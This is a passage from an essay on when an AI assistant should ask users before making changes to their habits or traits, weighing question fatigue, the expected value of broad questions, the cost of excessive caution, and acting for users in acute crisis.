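The interview by Klingefjord and colleagues took people a median of 15 minutes. Holding one for each of 200 small improvements would take an assistant and its user 50 hours. Shorter questions would help, but people get tired. Some of those who chose between kidney patients may have ended up looking at only one feature. If a user's answers are right 90% of the time at first and 70% by the fortieth question, the later questions do more harm than good.

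The rule already discourages trivial questions, because it subtracts a point for asking. Suppose a change has a hundredth of the stakes of the sleep example, so that it would either gain 0.1 points or lose 5. Asking about it has an expected benefit of only 0.0605 points, which is less than the point subtracted, so the assistant should drop the idea. But if one question covered 200 such changes and she answered it equally well for all of them, asking would have an expected net benefit of 200 × 0.0605 − 1 = 11.1 points.

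Broad questions are therefore much more worthwhile. The Cleveland Clinic's question is a good model. An assistant could ask a new user which three things about herself she would most hate to lose, and repeat the question every year or so. It would then check with her before doing anything that might affect those three. Elsewhere it could make small changes that she can easily undo, and show her a list of them.

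The more serious complaint is that caution leaves people with their afflictions. Every time the sleep app leaves a user alone, it gives up an expected 9.5 points to protect the few who would lose 500. If a trait has a 20% chance of being constitutive, an assistant following the rule leaves it alone, and four users in five wrongly keep a trait they would be better off without.

Better questions can recover some of this. At 20%, asking becomes worthwhile again once people answer correctly about 94% of the time. A proper conversation, perhaps with a sister or a doctor taking part, might reach that accuracy, but a pop-up on a phone won't. The assistant can also tell someone what his drinking is doing to his liver without taking any decision away from him.

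Some people need help before an assistant has time to find a better question. Sharma and colleagues say that when a user is in acute crisis, her immediate safety should come before her empowerment. The rule leads to the same conclusion, because the gain from acting is enormous and getting her help tonight leaves her able to object tomorrow.
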